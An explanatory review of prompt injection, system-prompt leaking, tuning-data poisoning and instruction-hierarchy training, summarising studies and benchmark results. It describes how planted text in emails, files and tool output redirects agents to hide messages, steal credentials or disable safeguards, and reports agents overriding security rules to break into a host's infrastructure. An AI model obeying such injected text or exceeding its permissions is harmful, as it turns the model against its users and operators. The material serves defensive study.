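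The two policies that go furthest are a US executive order and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both from July 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and lets sellers support their claim to neutrality by disclosing the system prompt. Guidance issued that December lists system prompts among the things agencies may ask about, but leaves them out of its section on testing models. The EU code requires developers of the most advanced models to write a description of how a model should behave, including its system prompt, and give it to the model's evaluators. The code does not require developers to keep a record of prompt versions or to have the model evaluated again when the prompt changes.

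Neumann and colleagues warn that rules of this kind can create a "false sense of control", because reading an instruction does not show how a model will act on it. Their review collected claims without ranking them by quality, and some contradictions probably arose because researchers tested different models on different tasks. For a regulator, though, that variation is the problem, because the same sentence may work in one product and fail in another, or in the same product after an update. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts when the July incident happened. An inspector can learn what a company intended by reading its prompt, but has to test the model with that prompt in place to learn what it does, and repeat the test whenever the company changes either one.

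## How instruction following creates an attack surface

A company can test how a model behaves under its system prompt, but the company writes only part of what the model reads. The kettle shop's review summariser also reads reviews, which anyone can post. If a review contains an instruction, the model may follow it instead of summarising. This kind of text is called a prompt injection. It comes from an untrusted source, and the model follows it even though neither the developer nor the user intended it as an instruction.

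Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The weakness became widely known after Riley Goodside posted examples on 11 September in which GPT-3 abandoned a translation because of a sentence in the text it was translating. On 12 September, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Preamble published its account on 22 September.

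Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old weakness in websites. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type text that the database runs as a command. Programs that used GPT-3 built their prompts the same way, by joining the developer's text to the user's.

### Joining two texts loses the boundary

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes such a program with an instruction $s$, some data $x$ and a model $f$. The program joins the two texts, written $s \oplus x$, and returns $f(s \oplus x)$. An attacker who controls the data leaves $s$ and $f$ unchanged and replaces $x$ with $\tilde{x}$, so that $f(s \oplus \tilde{x})$ carries out a task the attacker chose.

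Instruction tuning creates this attack surface because it raises the probability of responses that follow the instruction in the input, and its objective doesn't take into account who wrote that instruction. This is usually harmless in training, where each example contains one instruction and the developer wants the model to follow it. But when a shop deploys the model, the shop's rules and the customer's text reach it in one sequence, and both can contain instructions.

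Plain joining makes it impossible to tell them apart reliably. Consider two cases:

| | Written by the shop | Written by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Summarise this review in one sentence. | Answer in French. The kettle boils fast but the lid sticks. |
| Case 2 | Summarise this review in one sentence. Answer in French. | The kettle boils fast but the lid sticks. |

The shop wants a French summary only in case 2. But the joined text is the same in both:

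$$s_1 \oplus x_1 = s_2 \oplus x_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(s_1 \oplus x_1) = f(s_2 \oplus x_2)$$

A model computes identical probabilities for identical input, so if the same text could have come from the shop or a customer, no amount of training can make the model answer correctly in both cases. It can only infer from the wording which sentences the shop probably wrote. A heading or quotation marks around the review don't prove who wrote what, since a customer can type those too.

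The special tokens in a chat template restore the boundary. With the markers from the Supernova example, the two cases become $(8, s_1, 9, x_1, 10)$ and $(8, s_2, 9, x_2, 10)$, which differ because token 9 comes at a different place. This works as long as the software turns customers' text into ordinary tokens only, so that nobody can type a marker.

The model can now treat the two cases differently, but nothing guarantees that it will. Databases solved a similar problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such mechanism, because token 9 has only the effect that training gave it. *StruQ*, a defence that puts instructions and data in separate channels, therefore combines this format with a specially trained model.

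In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that there is a good chance developers will never eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection, because a model only predicts the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older kind of security flaw in which someone without privileges gets a privileged program to act for them.

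A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would be less useful. If a user asks an agent to set up a program by following the steps on a web page, the agent has to act on what the page says. In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) also warn that stripping suspected instructions from the data can make a model worse at some tasks. Whether the model should follow a sentence depends on what the user asked for, and a label on the source can't fully capture that.

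### Style and label

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the activations of four models for signs that role labels have the effect developers intend. They put the same passages of web text under each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only from differences the label caused.

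They then applied the classifier to messages that real users had written to chatbots. When they relabelled these messages as tool output, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, and "tool output" no more than 20%. In these models, the way a text was written affected the classifier's output far more than the label did.

A likely reason is that label and style almost always agree in training. Text labelled as a user's message reads like one, so a model can predict the right response from either cue, and training does little to teach it to follow the label when the two conflict. However, the classifier detects only one kind of pattern in the activations, so it may miss other ways a model represents the label. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion weights, and larger models may differ.

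### Users who override the developer

In direct prompt injection, the user writes the competing instruction. Perez and Ribeiro described such attacks in 2022. Direct prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, a broader term for getting a model to break its rules. Piet and colleagues count an attack as prompt injection if the rules were in the prompt, but not if the developer had trained them into the model.

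Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the system label helps a developer's instructions prevail over a user's in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in plain prose or in JSON, a data format. Each of eight models received one rule in the system message and the opposite one from the user. Given only one rule, the models followed it more than 94% of the time, so the rules themselves weren't hard. When the rules conflicted, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

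The system message also comes first, and a model might simply favour whatever it reads first. The team therefore put both rules in the user's message as a control and calculated

$$\Delta = P(\text{system rule wins}) - P(\text{first rule wins when both are in the user's message})$$

The system label made a large difference for Gemma 4 31B, where $\Delta$ was +0.45. $\Delta$ was also clearly positive for two other models and close to zero for two more, including Gemma 3 27B, whose template has no system role and merges the developer's text into the user's message. The remaining three models had a negative $\Delta$, as low as −0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B, which means they followed a rule less often when it came from the developer than when the user stated it first.

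Most of the 41 conflicts concerned form, wording or style, and a model might follow a safety rule more consistently. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested a wider range of rules, including limits on topics, data disclosure and tool use. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system rule in an average of 84.6% of conflicts with the user. They did worst with rules about which tools they may call, which is worrying because breaking one of those rules can have effects outside the conversation.

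With direct injection, a user can make the model do things that the developer relies on the system prompt to prevent. At the kettle shop, a customer might get the assistant to promise a refund after the 30-day limit, or to do homework at the shop's expense.

### Web pages and emails that redirect an agent

The user can also be the victim, as in indirect prompt injection, where the instruction sits in something the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page, an email or a file. Greshake and colleagues described this attack in 2023. It matters most for agents, because they can act on what they read. When the shop's assistant looked up an order, the record $r$ entered the sequence between tokens 12 and 10. If an outsider wrote part of $r$, such as the delivery notes, that text is now in the same sequence as the shop's rules and the customer's request.

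*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 leading models of late 2025. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the attacker's text. If the attack works, the assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant's final answer also hid what had happened, because most users see only that answer.

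The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate leaves a problem, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

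Real attempts aren't independent, and the participants had advantages that outsiders usually lack. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and they don't estimate how often attacks happen in practice.

Injections can do more damage when an agent works from a command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks such as debugging a program or deploying a system, with injections placed in files, settings and program output. On average, 19.6% of the attacks influenced what the agent did, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average includes old and very small models, and the agents had no added defences, so it is a poor guide to the best current products. Scores on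 a general knowledge and reasoning test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.28), which suggests that greater ability alone won't solve the problem. No model refused outright in more than 1% of the runs, so a refusal would seldom have alerted the user to an attack.

The benchmark by McCauley and colleagues tests both kinds of injection. Models kept to the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with tool output, 15 percentage points below their average for following the developer's rules when the user's messages conflicted with them. The two sets of tests contain different requirements, so the source of the conflicting text may not explain the whole gap.

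An attacker who redirects an agent can use whatever tools the agent has. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks meant to steal credentials, alter data, create administrator accounts, switch off safeguards and bring in unverified software. Criminals have begun to try the technique too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. This finding doesn't show how many of these attempts succeed.

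### Getting a model to reveal its system prompt

The system prompt is part of the model's input, and models are good at repeating text from their input, so a user who asks for the prompt may get it. Willison's 2022 post gives an example and also describes a Twitter bot whose replies revealed that its instructions were to be positive about remote work.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 revealed their system prompt, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

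A model can also make up a plausible prompt, so the team asked developers for confirmation where possible. Otherwise, it counted a leak only if at least seven of ten attempts gave the same content and two researchers agreed after reading the logs. This filters out inventions that change between attempts, though a model could in principle repeat the same invention.

About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction against revealing them. Such an instruction doesn't guarantee secrecy, since it competes with the user's request like any other rule. Judging whether it helps at all would require knowing how common such instructions were among the 136 applications that didn't leak.

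The damage depends on what the prompt contains. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application works, which is enough for a competitor to copy it. About 4.7% exposed material from private documents, 2.9% exposed the developer's personal details, and 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed secrets such as access keys. One popular travel planner included its map service key in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts themselves, and a company that keeps passwords and private data out of its prompt risks much less from a leak.

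### Corrupted examples in the tuning data

Prompt injection works while a model is in use. An attacker may also try to change the model earlier through data poisoning, which means getting corrupted examples into the instruction-tuning data. Long before instruction tuning, researchers knew of this problem in spam filters, which learn partly from messages that spammers write.

Instruction tuning is open to attack because the loss treats every pair of instruction and response alike, whoever wrote it. If some pairs contain a response that the developer wouldn't want, training makes that response more probable in similar situations. Some datasets, including LIMA's, contain examples from public websites where strangers can contribute. Others contain responses generated by another model, whose faults the trained model may copy.

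An attacker may not need to corrupt many training examples. The 30 conversations added to LIMA's training data show that a few dozen examples can noticeably change a model's behaviour, at least when the whole dataset is small. Those conversations were harmless and brought out an ability the model already had, so their effect doesn't measure how well an attack would work.

Poisoning the training data exposes every user of the model, because the unwanted behaviour is in the weights. A company that deploys the model can't remove the behaviour by editing its system prompt and may not notice it. If the corrupted examples all share an unusual phrase, the model may misbehave only when that phrase appears, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include it.

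### Models that never learned to follow instructions

If instruction tuning causes prompt injection, a model without it should be much harder to redirect. Piet and colleagues built such models in 2023 using a method called Jatmo. They attributed prompt injection to the shared channel for instructions and data and to the training that teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Jatmo is meant to remove both causes.

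A developer first collects inputs $D_i$ for one task, such as product reviews to summarise. An instruction-tuned teacher model $M$ receives the task prompt $P$ with each input and writes the output:

$$R_i = M(P \oplus D_i)$$

It doesn't matter if the teacher is vulnerable to prompt injection, because it is given only harmless inputs at this stage. The developer then fine-tunes a base model on the pairs $(D_i, R_i)$, without the prompt, to get a model $F$ with $F(D_i) \approx R_i$. In use, $F$ receives only the data. Its weights encode the task, so the input format has no place for an instruction.

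Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher and davinci-002 as the base model, with 400 or fewer examples for each of seven tasks. They attacked every task with thirteen injections, each placed at the start, middle and end of the data. The best attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo 87% of the time on average, but less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The Jatmo models' output quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

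An attack counted as successful only if the model output the attacker's word and nothing else. This rule misses partial successes, but when the team read the outputs for one task, they found only four among 3,900. A bigger weakness is that the Jatmo models differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo in two ways, since they started from a base model and were trained on a single task. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a single task might have been enough to protect it. Piet and colleagues expected it wouldn't be, because an instruction-tuned model can already interpret many tasks, but they didn't test this.

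### A retest with stronger attacks

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, added that comparison. They fine-tuned three base models and GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise beauty product reviews, using 1,500 examples without instructions. They then attacked each model with an adapted version of a program that generates and combines variants of injections. One set of 72 injections tried to make the model add a particular word to its summary, and another 72 tried to make it state the date. The table gives the percentage that worked and ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary:

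| Tuned model | ROUGE-L | Added the word | Stated the date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.29 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.33 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion weights | 0.43 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training on one task gave GPT-3.5 Turbo no protection, as Piet and colleagues had predicted. Starting from a base model helped considerably, but the attacks still worked in 10% to 25% of trials, far more often than in the original tests.

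However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Suri and McCrae list GPT-3.5 Turbo at 175 billion weights, 25 times as many as their largest base model. It also comes from a different company, which fine-tuned it through its own service, while the researchers trained LoRA adapters for the other models. Size alone doesn't explain the order of the results, since the 4-billion-weight Qwen was easier to redirect than the larger Llama, but within the Qwen family the larger model was more vulnerable.

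Summary quality is harder to rule out as an explanation for the differences in vulnerability. The models rank in the same order by ROUGE-L as by vulnerability, and Suri and McCrae suggest that there is a trade-off between doing the task well and resisting injections. A poor summariser may fail to carry out an injected task for the same reason that it summarises badly. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and the score favours the tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so the model was partly being compared with its own style.

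Some of the attack results are uncertain too. The date test counted any text in date format, or words such as "current date", as a success, so a summary that mentioned a date for another reason could be counted. The difference between the small Qwen and Llama is about two of 144 trials.

The original study fills some of these gaps. Both of its models came from OpenAI and performed almost equally well, but one was far easier to redirect. However, the original study used weaker attacks and lacked the tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the retest included. Together, the two studies make it likely that instruction tuning accounts for much of the vulnerability. Neither study ran the cleaner test of fine-tuning the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same task and attacking both in the same way.

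Instruction tuning can't be the only cause, because the base models still obeyed some injections. Suri and McCrae noticed that these models tended to respond to commands such as "append" or "rewrite" and attributed this to the tutorials and how-to pages in their pretraining data. Developers may also have included instruction data in pretraining, as later became common.

A further reason may be that tuning a base model for one task brings out some general ability to follow instructions. Jatmo is based on the assumption that this won't happen, but single-task experiments by Hewitt and colleagues suggest it can. Those experiments included Llama 2 7B, which Suri and McCrae also used.

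### What a single-task model gives up

An attacker can still manipulate a model tuned from a base model for one task. For example, someone who posts false reviews can make an accurate summariser produce a misleading summary without giving it any instruction. Piet and colleagues say their tuning method isn't meant to stop inputs designed to cause wrong answers. But the attacker can no longer count on the summariser to translate, write code or compose an email on request, because it mostly produces summaries.

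Jatmo gives up the flexibility that instruction tuning was supposed to provide, because the developer must again train separate weights for every task. It also doesn't work for a chat assistant, where each user's request is new. And it needs a base model that the developer is allowed to fine-tune, but Piet and colleagues noted in 2023 that providers were increasingly reluctant to offer one.

A developer can call on any ability of a general instruction follower with a sentence, and so can anyone else whose text reaches the model. Adding a tool extends what both can do. David C therefore advises developers to limit the tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person.

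The kettle shop could use a single-task model to summarize reviews, since that task needs no tools and rarely changes. A hostile review could then usually only spoil a summary. The website assistant needs a general model because it has to understand unforeseen complaints, look up orders and offer refunds. If it can issue refunds that the shop's rules allow, text from a customer or in an order record may also get it to issue refunds that they don't allow, unless the payment software checks the delivery date itself.

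## Training models to rank instructions by source

The kettle shop's payment software can check a delivery date because the refund rule is simple enough to program. Many rules in a system prompt are too complex to program, so model makers also train their models to rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. This trained ranking is called an instruction hierarchy.

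OpenAI researchers introduced training models to rank instructions by source in 2024 and tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They extended instruction tuning to examples with several instructions from different sources. For examples with compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, such as its subject, language and length, put the parts into messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer the whole request. In other examples, a lower-ranking message contradicted a higher-ranking one, and they trained the model to respond as it would have if it had never seen the lower-ranking message.

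The supervised stage uses the ordinary objective of instruction tuning, so only the choice of responses teaches the ranking.

### A rule for conflicts

OpenAI published a training dataset for this purpose in March 2026, and its makers, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, wrote the rule down formally. Start with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible responses and go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source $i$, then

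$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response is in both sets} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model keeps a source's constraints only if at least one response still satisfies them along with everything kept so far. Suppose the shop's assistant has read three messages:

| Message | Instruction | Responses that remain |
|---|---|---|
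| System, from the shop | Answer in English, in at most 50 words. | Short English answers |
| User | Give me three bullet points. | Short English answers in three bullet points |
| Tool, an order record | Answer in French. | Short English answers in three bullet points |

The bullet points are compatible with the shop's rule, so they stay. The third instruction no longer applies, because an answer can't be entirely in both English and French.

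Taken literally, the formula has two awkward consequences. First, it groups all of a source's requests together. If the customer asks for bullet points and French in the same message, no remaining response satisfies both, so the formula drops the bullet points along with the French. A sensible assistant would still use bullet points. Second, the formula accepts any instruction compatible with the ones above it. If the order record contains an instruction to end the answer by recommending a rival shop, a short English answer in three bullet points can follow it, even though the instruction is a prompt injection.

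*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) deals with such cases by widening the definition of conflict to include actions that go beyond what higher-ranking sources authorised. This is closer to what developers want, but a program can no longer check for conflict by comparing two sets of formatting rules.

### Published orders of authority

OpenAI's first hierarchy had three levels, from highest to lowest: system messages, user messages and tool output. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user, which separates the provider's rules from those of a company like the kettle shop. IH-Challenge uses this four-level order.

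OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions at five levels of authority, which are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules, while guidelines are defaults that developers and users can change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that these levels are fixed before anyone deploys the model. Tool output has no level of its own, so an instruction found in it, for example in an order record, has no authority unless someone higher up grants it.

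Anthropic's constitution for Claude ranks Anthropic first, then operators (its word for businesses that build on Claude), and then users. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information. OpenAI's order is similar, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) describes the two companies' policies as similar stacks of levels. But Anthropic says its order is not strict. Users have some protections that an operator cannot remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. OpenAI can achieve much the same by putting such protections at the root level. In practice, a strict order is easier to turn into training examples with one right answer, while Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgement.

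### How IH-Challenge creates conflicts

A model can break a system rule because it followed the user instead, or because the rule was too hard for it. Training on hard rules would mix up these two causes, so Guo and colleagues used rules that any strong model can follow when nothing interferes, such as including the word "kiwi", writing valid JSON or never revealing a PIN.

Each task has its own Python program to grade answers, because a model in training can learn to write answers that fool a language model acting as the judge. This excludes subjects such as jailbreaks, where no short program can decide whether an answer was acceptable.

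A language model drafted the tasks. Each draft contained a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, a grader, and a few sample responses that should pass or fail. The team kept a task only if its grader sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed the remaining tasks by hand. The grader checks only the high-ranking instruction, so it remains valid whatever message later fills the slot.

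During training, a second language model without safety training, the attacker, fills the slot. It proposes a message, gets feedback on whether the current version of the trained model breaks the rule, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries. The trained model then writes several responses to the final message, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that pass more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because they have to work on the trained model as it improves.

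In one example from the paper, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for its definition. A good response explains what a "picture element" is. This follows the rule and still helps the user, whereas a refusal would leave the question unanswered.

A model can protect every secret password in the dataset by refusing whenever it sees a password. To discourage this shortcut, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as one about a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these requests counted as a failure. Leaving them out made the model worse overall. Average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

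### What the training changed

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way, with a small share of other tasks mixed in to preserve its general abilities. Robustness is the share of conflicts in which the model keeps to the higher-ranking instruction. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 benchmarks | 0.841 | 0.941 |
| Robustness against human testers | 0.638 | 0.882 |
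| System–user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer–user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (includes prompt injection) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The average combines tests that resemble the training tasks with others that don't. In two of the public benchmarks, for example, the model has to guard a password or an access code, much as it did in training. The rows for conflicts between system, developer and user messages are better evidence that the skill carries over, because they come from longer conversations that people wrote to trick earlier OpenAI models. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe responses also fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although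 a program couldn't have graded those conversations as it did the training tasks. The training had apparently taught the model something about authority in general.

Yet the model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages. OpenAI has a direct interest in these conflicts, which arise when a company instructs the model to do something the provider forbids. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary chats, which mostly involve no conflict. Its win rate there fell by five points and its preference score by six. A provider has to weigh that loss, spread over all users, against fewer successful attacks.

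The human test is the most demanding in the table. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. Those who beat a given kind of task on a given model shared a bounty, usually $510. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original GPT-5 Mini and 52 against the trained version. They still beat the trained model on about 12% of the tasks, compared with 36% for the original. When the same model also checked each answer for violations before release, the figure was 7%.

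When the team trained another model by reinforcement learning to attack the finished GPT-5 Mini, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily. The perfect score on OpenAI's internal injection test, which uses fixed attacks, is therefore weak evidence that the model can resist an attacker who adapts.

### Conflicts between whole tasks

The training conflicts in IH-Challenge always involve a constraint, such as a banned word or a required format. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that neither this dataset nor HieraSuite, a similar one from NVIDIA, contains conflicts between two goals. A goal is what the model should accomplish, such as "summarise this paper", and a constraint limits how it does so, such as "in exactly three bullet points".

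They built 9,544 examples of the missing kind from pairs of small text-processing jobs. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message asks it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. Each instruction treats the other as material to work on. If $s$ is the system message, $u$ the user's message, and $T_s$ and $T_u$ the operations they ask for, then

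$$y_{\text{right}} = T_s(u), \qquad y_{\text{wrong}} = T_u(s)$$

A short program computes both outputs, so nobody has to judge the answers. The team then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

Conflict resistance is a model's score on a task with a conflict divided by its score on the same task without one. A model that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% under conflict has a resistance of 75%. Averaged over four public benchmarks, training raised resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. The benchmarks contained nothing like the letter-swapping jobs. In one case, a file in a software project contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen tried to run it, whereas the trained version summarised the project and asked first.

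Adding the new examples to 6,306 from HieraSuite gave gains of 18.0 and 10.5 points over the HieraSuite examples alone. The combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the new examples improve a model already trained on IH-Challenge. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every comparison. The team ran no attacks designed against their own models, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold under such attacks.

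### More sources than message roles

Chen and colleagues open with an incident in which OpenAI agents, during an evaluation, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages. The usual message roles don't include one for other agents, and they put the administrator of a group chat in the same role as an ordinary member, since both are users.

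Zhang and colleagues proposed in April 2026 to write a priority number beside each instruction in the text and state at the top that the lower number wins. Developers could then define as many levels as they need. To test whether models can follow this scheme, they made 853 tasks with up to twelve levels. In the programming half, the model had to solve a problem while following the winning rule on, for example, indentation or naming style.

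The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A task counts as completed only if the model follows every winning instruction, and tasks in the other half have almost thirteen of these on average. Models failed a similar standard in the tests with long lists of rules, even when no instructions conflicted.

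Zhang and colleagues separated the two difficulties by keeping the number of winning instructions fixed while increasing the number of levels and conflicts. Going from six levels without conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts lowered accuracy by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% with extensive reasoning. Models were also sensitive to details that should make no difference. When the team slightly changed the priority numbers without changing their order, GPT-5.4 switched between success and failure on 16.4% of the programming tasks.

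Developers had trained these models on fixed roles, not on numbers in the text, so the low scores don't show that the models can't handle more levels. Written numbers also have a weakness that role markers lack, because an attacker can type a high priority next to a malicious instruction unless the software filters it out. Zhang and colleagues left that risk for later work and assumed that a trusted party assigns the numbers.

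### Where reasoning models go wrong

In June 2026, Kariyappa and Suh studied the written reasoning of three models to find the earliest mistake that led each to follow the wrong instruction, because the final answer alone doesn't show the cause. A model may overlook an instruction, notice both instructions but rank them wrongly, or rank them correctly but still write an answer that breaks the rule.

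Researchers took existing tests in which a user's request conflicts with the system message and inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the two. Failures generally became more common with more exchanges, and their cause changed. Qwen3.6 35B's failures at first came mostly from ranking the instructions wrongly, but with more text in between, the model increasingly failed to mention the system's instruction at all. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reasoned correctly and then broke the rule. In one example of this kind of failure, a system message forbade revealing an access code and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, then wrote pseudocode that contained it.

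Such errors need different remedies. More practice at ranking instructions won't help a model that has lost track of the rule, and a reminder won't help one that already takes the rule into account. The diagnosis is uncertain because a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that determined its answer, and because another language model sorted the failures.

In a separate experiment, the system message told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user later asked for a response in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases with one exchange inserted between the two instructions, and in none with eight. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

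They turned this into two checks that need no training. One runs alongside the main response, looks for conflicts in the input, and restarts the response with a warning if it finds one. The other reads the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a rule. Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, checking the draft cut failures on formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99% but made the typical response 48% slower. Against an attacker that adapted its messages, the better check for GPT-5.3 cut successful attacks by only 45%. The input check had detected nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model failed on those even after receiving the warning.

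### Current scores

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer give the broadest comparison from outside the companies that make the models. Overall scores on their benchmark ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. GPT-5.4, which had completed under 40% of the many-level tasks, scored 98.3% on conflicts between system and user instructions and 97.2% on conflicts between user instructions and tool output. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in tool output.

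The average model protected private information from such instructions in 80.3% of cases but kept to the required language, wording or format in only 49.8%. An instruction to leak data looks more dangerous than one to answer in capital letters, so models may have learned partly to recognise harmful requests and only partly to distinguish requests by source.

Developers can state the hierarchy in the system prompt, but how much this helps depends on the model's ability to follow it. A detailed warning about prompt injection raised Grok 4.20's score on tool conflicts from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

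For newer models, the figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a system card, a report on a model's safety tests. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the card, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect prompt injections. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%. For the previous generation, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol failure rates of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones. If the tests are comparable, indirect attacks succeed about a quarter less often on GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol is no longer the newest model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

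The attacks in these tests come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find injections. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers, so the tests are not easy. But OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so they may resist GPT-Red better than they resist attackers that use other methods.

A score of 97.13% means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed. As with the public competition's success rates, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be

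$$1 - 0.9713^{100} \approx 95\%$$

For direct attacks, at 99.99%, the same calculation gives 1%. On these figures, a chat assistant that reads only its user's messages is fairly safe from a hundred attempts, but an agent that reads strangers' emails is not.

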